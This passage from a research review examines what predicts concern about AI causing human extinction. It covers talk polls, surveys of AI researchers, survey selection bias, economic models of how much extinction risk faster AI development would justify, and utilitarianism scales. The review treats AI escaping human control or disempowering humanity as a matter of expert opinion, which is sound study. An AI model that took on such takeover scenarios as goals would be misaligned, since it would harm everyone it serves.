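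The poll asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments:

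| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

Nobody's personality changed during the hour, so the arguments or the occasion must have caused the shift. The mean rose by about 0.26 in log-odds, roughly two thirds of the 0.4 that a single trait contributed in the illustrative calculation about forecasters. An evening's discussion may therefore matter about as much as a sizeable difference in one trait. But Kestin and Soares didn't check whether the change lasted, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. More than 60% of the audience didn't change their answer.

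Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This seems to contradict Field, but selection is a likely reason. People who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it rarely attend a talk with that title, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most newcomers. That would hide a link between familiarity and concern even if one exists among AI experts generally. Most of the audience also came from outside academia, and only ten people called themselves experts.

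### Disagreements over mechanisms and over values

If experts' concern depends on moral outlook, their arguments should conflict over what is good or bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such conflicts in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many prominent AI researchers. They used several language models to extract the conclusions and supporting premises from each guest's remarks about AI, and to class each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation (a judgment about what is desirable).

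On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and 7,526 of the pairs had incompatible conclusions. They then used the models to identify the premises on which each pair conflicted. A conflict counted as a "root" if it would remain after the pair's other conflicts were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
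|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. Yann LeCun, who considers the risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values matter more in the podcast's debate about AI companions, where speakers disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can be a good one. But that part of the sample is small, so the excess of value conflicts there could be due to chance.

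These results fit the adversarial collaboration among forecasters, in which the two sides also differed mainly over what AI would do. They count against the idea that optimists and pessimists about extinction simply have different moral priorities. They are weaker evidence about temperament, because James thought philosophers give impersonal reasons instead of citing their temperament, and a causal claim is that kind of reason. An anxious guest and a calm one might find different mechanisms plausible because of their dispositions, but the transcripts would show only that they disagreed about mechanisms. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold the premises they do.

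The topic also makes this result more likely. Whether AI is likely to escape human control is mostly a question about what will happen, so arguments about it rest on causes and forecasts. Values have more influence on judgments about what risk is worth taking. The models also had to infer many values that speakers left unstated, and they classed 42.5% of the evaluative premises as implicit. If they missed others, they would have undercounted moral disagreement.

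Arguments for pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones, which bears on the idea that pessimists are more willing to trust long arguments. Pessimism was still associated with longer arguments after the researchers adjusted for topic, profession, gender and date. But a difference of less than half a premise is too small to suggest two distinct styles of thinking.

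### Expectations about AGI

Beliefs about how far AI will advance also predict concern in the largest of the expert surveys. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. The team sorted 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

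O'Donovan and colleagues present this as correcting the public debate's emphasis on extinction. The figure shows that extinction is rarely a researcher's top worry, but someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked researchers for a probability. On one version of the question, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the mean was 16.2%. Researchers who gave such estimates could easily still worry more about other risks.

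The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. "Alignment and control" had another 4.0%, and "disempowerment" had 1.0%. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, because one answer could fall into up to three categories. That would still be less than the share for misinformation.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who thought it wasn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). O'Donovan and colleagues could have compared 51 categories across five variables, which would produce about a dozen significant results by chance, but with this many respondents the gap between 5% and 1% is too large to be one of them.

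The researchers who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI doesn't imply wanting to slow down. A trait that made people expect AGI could therefore have effects on policy views that cancel out.

Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of researchers in universities and companies worried about existential risk. Those in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, so where researchers work may affect their views of the public's fears more than their own fears.

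Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, come closer to testing personal characteristics. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI might have subjective experience, meaning a point of view from which it perceives and feels. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the median member of the public put it at 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100.

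In this study, use of generative AI predicted researchers' forecasts, but age, gender, religiosity and political orientation did not. Researchers who had tried generative AI once or twice and stopped gave a median date of 2088 for a 50% chance, while those who used it several times a day gave 2043. Using AI may make it seem more capable, or people who expect a lot from it may use it more. None of the five factors predicted the public's forecasts.

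Political and religious outlook were more closely related to views on policy. Among the public, people further to the right were less supportive of immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, and religious people were more supportive of regulation and bans. The results for researchers are harder to trust because the sample included few women, each respondent saw only some of the policy questions, and Dreksler and colleagues didn't correct these analyses for the number of tests. Among these researchers, women were more likely than men to support regulation now, but also more likely to support no regulation at all. Beliefs about machine experience also differ from beliefs about catastrophe.

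### Cultural values before ChatGPT

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) tested social values more thoroughly in two older surveys, from April and May 2021. The surveys covered 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just completed an AI course. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-skepticism (discomfort with new technology and distrust of its developers). They predate ChatGPT and didn't ask about extinction, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

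Among the public, the four values explained a good deal that demographics did not. A model with no direct effect of values on attitudes explained 11% of the variation in whether people thought AI would benefit society and 8% in support for government regulation. Adding those effects raised the figures to 26% and 20%. Part of the improvement is close to circular, because people who agree with one of the techno-skepticism items, "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", will tend to worry about AI.

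O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the students experts, although only about 12% worked directly in AI. The student sample was too small to fit the full model. In a simpler exploratory analysis, values were linked to support for AI in broadly similar ways among students and the public.

The students were much more convinced than the public that AI benefits society, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues think the students' background and values may matter more than professional self-interest, even though their careers depended on computing. One reason is that the students were slightly less positive than the public about recommendation systems, which are among the industry's most profitable uses of AI. They were also younger, more often male, and less sceptical of technology, all of which were associated with support for AI among the public. The course may have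 changed the students' values, or people with those values may have been more likely to take it.

### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Selection affects the results of expert surveys at two stages, starting with who enters a profession. People who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and people who think the danger is imaginary rarely work on preventing it. Machine learning researchers would then be less worried than equally well-informed people elsewhere, and safety researchers more worried, even if neither job changed anyone's mind. Temperament could also influence which career people choose.

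In the second stage, those invited decide whether to answer the survey. About 15% answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. Response rates were about 10% for Field's survey, 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, and 6.2% for the researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' study.

Surveys can overstate concern if worried researchers are more likely to respond. For example, suppose 20% of all AI researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe, and they are twice as likely as the others to respond. With an overall response rate of 15%, 25% of the worried researchers and 12.5% of the others would take part. A third of the respondents would then be seriously worried, compared with a fifth of the field.

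Critics of the surveys that Grace runs at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, think something like this happened. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the reasons that several researchers gave for objecting to it or staying out:

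- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, partly because some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines better than humans at every task.
- Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.
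- Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said that she generally ignores requests for more work from strangers. She suspected that junior people, and people keen to be heard, are more likely to answer.

Only Dietterich's reason suggests that the survey lost sceptics in particular. Mitchell's would remove busy, senior people whatever they thought about extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives her suspicion some support, reporting that respondents to a 2019 survey had lower h-indexes, which measure how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work. Some critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. This could affect what it asks and who trusts it enough to answer.

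Grace replied in Scientific American that at least one survey should ask AI researchers about extinction, and that views within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, she also argues that the invitations were too vague to selectively attract people interested in extinction. But people can still leave once they see the questions, as Dietterich's case shows. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found no sign of a large bias.

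Such checks cover only what researchers can find out about people who don't respond. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the AI Impacts series, compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't responded. The groups were similar in citations, seniority, gender and country. The researchers concluded that these characteristics couldn't have caused a large bias, but that unmeasured ones still could.

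It is hard to get answers from non-respondents. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey in which one invited speaker at an AI conference refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The organisers then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, and three did. All three expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, which doesn't support the idea that sceptics had chosen not to respond. But three people are too few to be conclusive, and those who still refused may have been the most sceptical.

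Temperament is one of the unmeasured characteristics. Conscientious researchers may be more likely to finish a long survey, and agreeable ones may be more likely to accept a stranger's request to take it. This would bias a survey's estimate of concern only if those traits are related to concern, and nobody has measured that relationship among AI experts at this scale.

### The predictors and the missing personality data

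| Predictor | Evidence | Did the researchers control for personality? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety | Field: correlation of -0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated | No |
| Profession | Field: safety researchers far more concerned, but probably only seven of them. Karanam: existential worry about equal in universities and companies | No |
| Peer group | Not measured separately from profession | No |
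| Causal beliefs and forecasts | Koçak and colleagues: about two thirds of root disagreements over existential risk | No, and they studied only the reasons people gave |
| Moral values | Koçak and colleagues: about 11% of root disagreements over existential risk | No |
| Belief that AGI is inevitable | O’Donovan and colleagues: 5% against 1% most worried about existential risk or alignment | No |
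| Use of generative AI | Dreksler and colleagues: heavy users expect AI with subjective experience sooner | No |
| Age, gender, religiosity and politics | Dreksler and colleagues: no clear link with researchers' forecasts of subjective experience | No |
| Cultural values | O’Shaughnessy and colleagues: predicted the public's attitudes in 2021, with similar patterns among students | Only for general risk aversion, one of the four values |
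| Hearing the arguments | Kestin and Soares: average estimate up by about 6 points after an hour | Partly, since they compared the same people before and after |

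## How do risk attitudes affect support for faster or slower AI development?

In the toy calculation about fast development, Ana and Ben agreed on the probability of catastrophe but wanted opposite policies because one thought the loss would be much worse. Different attitudes to risk could also have divided them, without either being mistaken. Economists often express a person's attitude to risk as a single number. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) used that number to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

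### A gamble with everyone's life

The number describes how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Let c be a person's consumption, scaled so that today's average is 1, and let u(c), their utility, be how good life is at that level. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA),

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion and ū is a constant. When γ is 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + log c, which economists call log utility. Each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. A person with a high γ therefore gains little from winning a bet and suffers a lot from losing it.

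Suppose AI will either raise everyone's consumption tenfold, with probability 1 − p, or kill everyone, with probability p. Death has a utility of zero. Jones starts from the usual estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. This sets current utility at 6, on a scale where marginal utility (the rate at which extra consumption adds to utility) is 1 at today's level. If u(10) is the utility of ten times today's consumption, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × u(10) is greater than 6, so the highest acceptable p is 1 − 6/u(10).

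| Risk aversion (γ) | Utility now | Utility at ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable p | Highest acceptable p for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

If two people both put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, the one with log utility (a risk aversion, γ, of 1) should want to go ahead with AI development, and the more risk-averse one, with a γ of 2, should want to stop it.

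The reason, shown in the last column, is that with a γ of 2, utility can never rise above 7, however rich people become. Tenfold consumption already brings it to 6.9, so infinite wealth would add almost nothing more, while extinction would still mean losing today's utility of 6. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption justifies almost any risk. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1.

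In Jones's own, more gradual model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times people's consumption. They should stop using the AI once it is worth ten times their consumption, because beyond that point the 1% risk outweighs the 10% growth. With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that they should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. With a γ of 2 they should stop after 4.5 years and a 4% risk, and with a γ of 3 after 2.4 years and a 2% risk.

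If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to five times consumption. Life is already worth more than that, so nobody should start, whatever their γ. A disagreement over one percentage point of annual risk can therefore matter more than a large difference in risk aversion.

Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should be more willing to gamble. In the tenfold example with a γ of 2, someone living on half the average consumption should accept a risk of up to 26%, while someone living on twice the average should accept only up to 6%. Both have the same γ, so support for faster development isn't by itself a sign of a bolder character.

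Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of scenarios. If nobody can eliminate the extinction risk, a realistically risk-averse planner acting for humanity may prefer not to build AI that can replace all human labour. This preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit. Even a planner who wants to go ahead would pay a great deal to make AI safer, so people with very different attitudes to risk could agree on funding safety research while disagreeing about speed.

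The models also contain a moral assumption that is easy to mistake for a risk attitude. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, often because they value future generations, and they would accept less risk than the table shows, even with log utility.

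### Measuring willingness to take risks

The coefficient γ describes preferences over consumption, and neither personality scales nor the usual survey questions about risk measure it.

Suppose researchers offer people a choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the coin toss is worth $988 if γ is 1, $976 if γ is 2 and $963 if γ is 3. People with any of these values should take the $1,000, even though the extinction risks they would accept range from 8% to 28%. A person who prefers the toss may enjoy gambling, or may not care about a difference of a few dollars. The question probably measures how people feel about uncertainty more than how quickly their utility flattens. That feeling may still affect their views on AI, but Jones's figures don't predict how.

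Questions about people's general willingness to take risks have a different weakness, because the same person can be bold about some things and timid about others. A climber may keep all their savings in the bank. In 2002 the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a scale with separate items for financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, and found that few people were consistently bold or cautious across all of them. None of these areas is much like the risk of extinction from AI, which a few companies and governments take on everyone's behalf. Most alignment researchers scored near the middle of the general risk-taking scale, but their scores may therefore be a poor guide to how much extinction risk they would tolerate.

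Weber and colleagues also found that differences in risk-taking mostly reflected how dangerous and how rewarding people thought an activity was, rather than how they felt about danger itself. Dawson (2023) similarly argues in *Gender differences in optimism, loss aversion and attitudes towards risk* that when people rate their willingness to take risks, they combine how likely they think a bad outcome is with how painful they think it would be. In British panel data, men's greater financial optimism and women's greater aversion to financial losses explained a substantial part of the gap between the sexes in this willingness.

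Asking people how willing they are to take risks blurs the distinction between estimating a risk and tolerating it. If pessimists describe themselves as unwilling to take risks, and also think AI catastrophe is more likely, then a survey will find that "risk aversion" predicts support for slowing AI even if everyone would accept the same probability of disaster. To separate the two, researchers need to ask respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is, or give them a probability to assume.

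### Precaution and perceived danger

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is the idea that people introducing something new should wait until they are reasonably convinced it is safe. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and asked how much they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise "before releasing more AI applications".

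Agreement predicted concern about AI much better than it predicted opposition to developing it. Each extra point on the seven-point scale went with 0.22 points more concern about outcomes such as AI scams and faked election material, but only 0.07 points less support for developing AI further. From "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", that corresponds to about 1.3 points more concern and 0.4 points less support. By comparison, people who strongly agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate, while planning for side effects, supported development by about 2.3 points more than those who strongly disagreed.

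Palm and colleagues put the item on precaution and the item on giving Silicon Valley a free hand into the same regression. People who want caution will often oppose that freedom, so including the second item probably reduced the estimated effect of the first. The precaution item also mentions AI, so it partly measures opinions about AI and can't show that a generally cautious disposition causes them. To test that, researchers would need to ask about precaution with new medicines, pesticides or food additives and see whether the answers predict views on AI.

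Several larger effects in this literature come from perceived risk, which is a belief rather than an attitude toward risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that perceived risk strongly predicted support for slowing or banning AI. It measured perceived risk with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and three about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. Demographic characteristics and exposure to AI explained 6 to 8% of the variation in policy views. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Two people who both think AI will probably do harm would get the same perceived risk score even if one is horrified and the other indifferent. Such differences could explain some of the remaining 54% of the variation, along with measurement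 noise and other factors the survey left out.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern internationally. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose the safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than the innovation-first ones (roughly 56% to 44%). The preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or its consequences unpredictable. It was weakest in China and India, and in China it fell just short of statistical significance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest, but didn't test, that people in both countries care more about economic growth, which would fit Jones's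 argument about poorer populations.

### Risk and the gender gap

Women are more sceptical of AI than men in many surveys, and they tend to describe themselves as less willing to take risks. Researchers have long studied a similar gap for other hazards. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated a wide range of environmental health risks lower than white women or people of colour did. A minority of white men with very low ratings produced most of the difference, and these men were better educated, richer and more conservative than average. Dan Kahan and colleagues later attributed the pattern to cultural identity, arguing that men who value hierarchy and individual freedom dismiss claims of danger that would threaten the activities that give them status.

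Palm and colleagues found that women were more concerned about AI and less supportive of its development than men, even after controlling for precaution, trust in science and political party. Being white had no clear link with any of the attitudes they measured. However, they didn't compare white men with everyone else, so they didn't test the older finding about white men.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues tested whether attitudes to risk explain the gap between men's and women's views of AI. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* that they surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians and measured risk orientation by asking them to choose between a certain $1,000 and the coin toss. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 10, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's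 *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Women chose the certain payment more often. Among people who preferred the toss, men and women saw AI as about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among those who chose the certain payment.

So the gap can't come simply from there being more cautious women than cautious men, because then cautious men and cautious women would give similar ratings. As a rough check, if we guess that 75% of women and 60% of men took the certain payment, cautious people of both sexes would have to rate AI more than three points riskier than bold people do for that difference alone to produce the gap of 0.49 points (0.49 ÷ 0.15). More likely, caution affects women's views of AI more than men's, perhaps because women have more reason to expect losses. Borwein and colleagues note that women without a university degree more often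 work in jobs that AI could disrupt.

Their experiment comes closer to isolating risk attitude because it gave respondents a probability. They read about a company considering generative AI, with a stated chance, ranging from 100% down to 30%, that the change would create more jobs than it destroyed. Men and women were equally supportive at 100%, but at 30% women's average support was 2.63 out of five and men's was 2.98. Since both saw the same figure, different estimates of the odds can't easily explain the gap, unless women were more inclined to doubt the figure.

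In Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), Magistro concluded that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". But the experiment doesn't rule out that women expect to bear more of the job losses, because a lower chance of job gains makes the offer worse as well as less certain. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and disappears at 0%, when everyone knows that the company won't add jobs. The gap should therefore shrink again as the chance approaches zero if women dislike uncertainty itself, but keep growing if they expect to bear more of the losses. Extending the experiment to 0% would help distinguish these explanations.

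Women worry more than men about some dangers from AI but not others. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 people, women were slightly more afraid of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95 for men), while men were slightly more anxious about AI replacing them at work (2.95 against 2.83). If women were more anxious because of a general aversion to risk, they should score higher on both. Socialisation may matter as well. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* also found more anxiety about AI among women, which it attributes to stereotypes that discourage women from acquiring technical skills and make the technology feel inaccessible to them. On that account, the anxiety has more to do with experience than with temperament.

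Few of these questions concern extinction, and a worker who is reluctant to see an employer adopt a chatbot may not think laboratories should stop building more capable systems. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, women did support slowing AI more than men did, and the gap was wider on banning advanced AI. The survey didn't measure risk orientation, so it is still conjecture that risk orientation explains those gaps.

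### What a cautious person might fear

Caution favours slower AI development only if going slowly is safer. A cautious person may not want a slowdown if they also fear cancer, a hostile state with better AI, or dying a few years before a cure arrives.

Jones's second model shows how much cures could matter. In it, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and without AI the economy grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate and so double life expectancy to 200 years.

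| Risk aversion (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The bold society accepts about 18 times as much risk as the most cautious one without the medical advances, but only about twice as much with them. Extra wealth quickly loses its value for a risk-averse person, but extra years of life don't in this model, so longer lives can offset the risk of losing life to extinction. Two people with the same risk aversion (γ) can therefore disagree sharply about how fast to develop AI because only one of them expects it to cure diseases.

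*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. It assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises their life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any p below 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

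A cautious patient might still refuse the operation. Bostrom accounts for such caution by applying constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) to years of life, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from health economics. In the simple calculation above, that coefficient lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. In Bostrom's fuller models, where safety improves while people wait, it makes the best delay somewhat longer.

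But 0.26 may be too low for a decision like this. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Someone with a coefficient of 0.26 would also refuse it, but they would accept up to a 40% chance of death, which still sounds reckless. A coefficient of 0.8 seems closer to how people feel about gambling with their lives. Someone with that coefficient would accept up to a 13% chance of death to double their life, and the highest risk they would accept for superintelligence would fall from 93% to about 51%.

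Even then, many of these limits are higher than most published estimates of the danger, and they have provoked strong reactions. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so anyone who also values future generations may set a much lower limit.

If people reasoned as these models suggest, the old, the sick and the poor should be most in favour of fast AI development, since they have the least to lose by taking the risk. Surveys don't show this clearly. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, older Americans supported slowing AI more than younger ones did. Richer Americans were more supportive of bans, as Jones's argument would predict, but not of slowing development. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, support for regulation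 rose with both age and income, yet people with high incomes, higher education and senior jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. Most respondents have probably never thought of AI as a possible treatment for ageing, so their answers reflect other hopes and fears.

The models also produce policies that don't fit on a scale from slow to fast. For many of Bostrom's settings, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, because safety researchers learn fastest when they have the actual system to study. Someone who wanted this plan out of caution could truthfully say they support either rapid development or a pause.

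Rivalry between countries can lead a cautious person to oppose a pause. An American might think that a pause by American companies alone would cut the risk of catastrophe from those companies' mistakes by 2 percentage points, but add 3 points by letting a less careful rival develop advanced AI first. The more this person dreads a catastrophe, the more firmly they should oppose that pause. But they should strongly support a pause that both countries observe, which would bring the 2-point reduction without the 3-point increase. If a survey asks only whether AI development should slow down, their answer will depend on which pause they have in mind.

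## What do utilitarianism scales measure, and who scores high on them?

Jones and Bostrom judge AI development by adding up its expected benefits and harms for everyone alive. Utilitarians judge all actions in roughly this way. They think the right act produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Many people recoil from this idea when it means harming someone, and psychologists have tried to find out who accepts it.

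Researchers usually measure utilitarianism with sacrificial dilemmas. In the footbridge case, a runaway train car is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Researchers call pushing him the utilitarian answer because it saves more lives. As many as 90% of people reject that answer, and some psychologists consider rejecting it a mistake.

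Bartels and Pizarro (2011) wanted to know what the other 10% are like. For *The mismeasure of morals*, they gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas of this kind and questionnaires on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and the feeling that life is meaningless. The psychopathy questionnaire measures callousness, low empathy and thrill-seeking, with items such as "I like to see fist-fights". Willingness to sacrifice someone correlated at 0.38 with psychopathy, 0.35 with Machiavellianism and 0.21 with meaninglessness. Adjusting for sex and for the habit of giving socially acceptable answers barely weakened the link with psychopathy. Only students who scored high on these scales favoured sacrifice on average.

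Bartels and Pizarro concluded that the dilemmas can't distinguish someone who cares about the five workmen from someone who is indifferent to the stranger who would be killed to save them. Treating the utilitarian answer as correct would instead seem to imply that the best moral judges include people who don't much mind killing.

Other evidence on psychopathy is less consistent. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* reports a similar result in China, where people with strong psychopathic traits were 0.36 standard deviations more willing to act than people with weak ones. But several earlier studies of offenders and psychiatric patients found no reliable link, perhaps because those participants had reasons to appear normal. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* notes that researchers disagree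 about whether the link comes from primary psychopathy (roughly, callousness), secondary psychopathy (roughly, impulsiveness) or both.

### Building the Oxford scale

In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found that people who favoured sacrifice were no more altruistic than others, but were more egocentric and identified less with humanity as a whole. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) proposes that this is because utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways, and the dilemmas test only one.

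One break is impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's well-being counts equally, even when acting on it requires great sacrifice from oneself or those close to one. The other is instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people when that produces a better overall result. The philosopher Peter Singer is known for both. In 2017 an effective altruism club at a Canadian university invited him to speak because of his arguments for giving to the world's poor, and disability activists stopped the talk because he defends killing severely disabled infants in some circumstances. Someone with psychopathic traits might push the stranger off the bridge but would probably not endorse impartial beneficence.

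To measure the two separately, Kahane and colleagues collected more than 200 items from earlier research. Most were variations on the trolley problem, and the team added others from the philosophical literature. They then cut the list to 94 statements. Eleven moral philosophers, including Singer and some opponents of utilitarianism, rated how well each statement would separate utilitarians from non-utilitarians. After revisions, 960 people recruited online rated how much they agreed with the remaining 77 statements.

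The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They found four groups: impartial beneficence, instrumental harm, rejection of traditional morality, and willingness to lie or break promises. They dropped the group on lying and promises because hardly anyone thinks lying is always wrong, so accepting some lies doesn't mark a person as a utilitarian. They dropped the group on traditional morality because plenty of secular people who reject traditional rules about sex and punishment aren't utilitarians. They then cut more items, leaving the nine-item Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS).

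Five items measure impartial beneficence, including one to the effect that people should feel obliged to donate a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. Four measure instrumental harm, including one that would permit torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and researchers average the ratings for each subscale and for the whole scale.

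The subscale names are broader than the items. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* classes three of the five beneficence items as duties to help others and one as the view that failing to help is as bad as doing harm. Only the remaining one is directly about treating strangers and loved ones equally. Someone who believes in heroic self-sacrifice but puts family first could therefore score fairly high. One of the four items on the other subscale concerns temporary political oppression, so disliking authoritarian government will lower a person's score.

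Few members of the public score high. In a second sample of 282 people, most of them women, the average was 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm, both below the neutral point of 4. Only 4% averaged 5 or more on the whole scale.

### Two profiles

The two subscales were almost unrelated in the general population, correlating at 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in the second. This is partly because the researchers removed an item that mixed harm with impartiality, though one item can't account for most of the independence. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale: Psychometric properties of a French adaptation* (Carron, Blanc and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar correlation, 0.07, among 552 people in France who answered a translated version. A model with two factors fitted their answers far better than a model with one (0.93 against 0.41 on an index where 1 is a perfect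 fit).

The table gives the correlations with other traits and attitudes. Kahane and colleagues took theirs from the sample of 282.

| | Impartial beneficence, US | Instrumental harm, US | Impartial beneficence, France | Instrumental harm, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | -0.16 | 0.29 | -0.15 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | -0.19 | not measured | not measured |
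| Religiosity | 0.15 | -0.06 | not measured | not measured |
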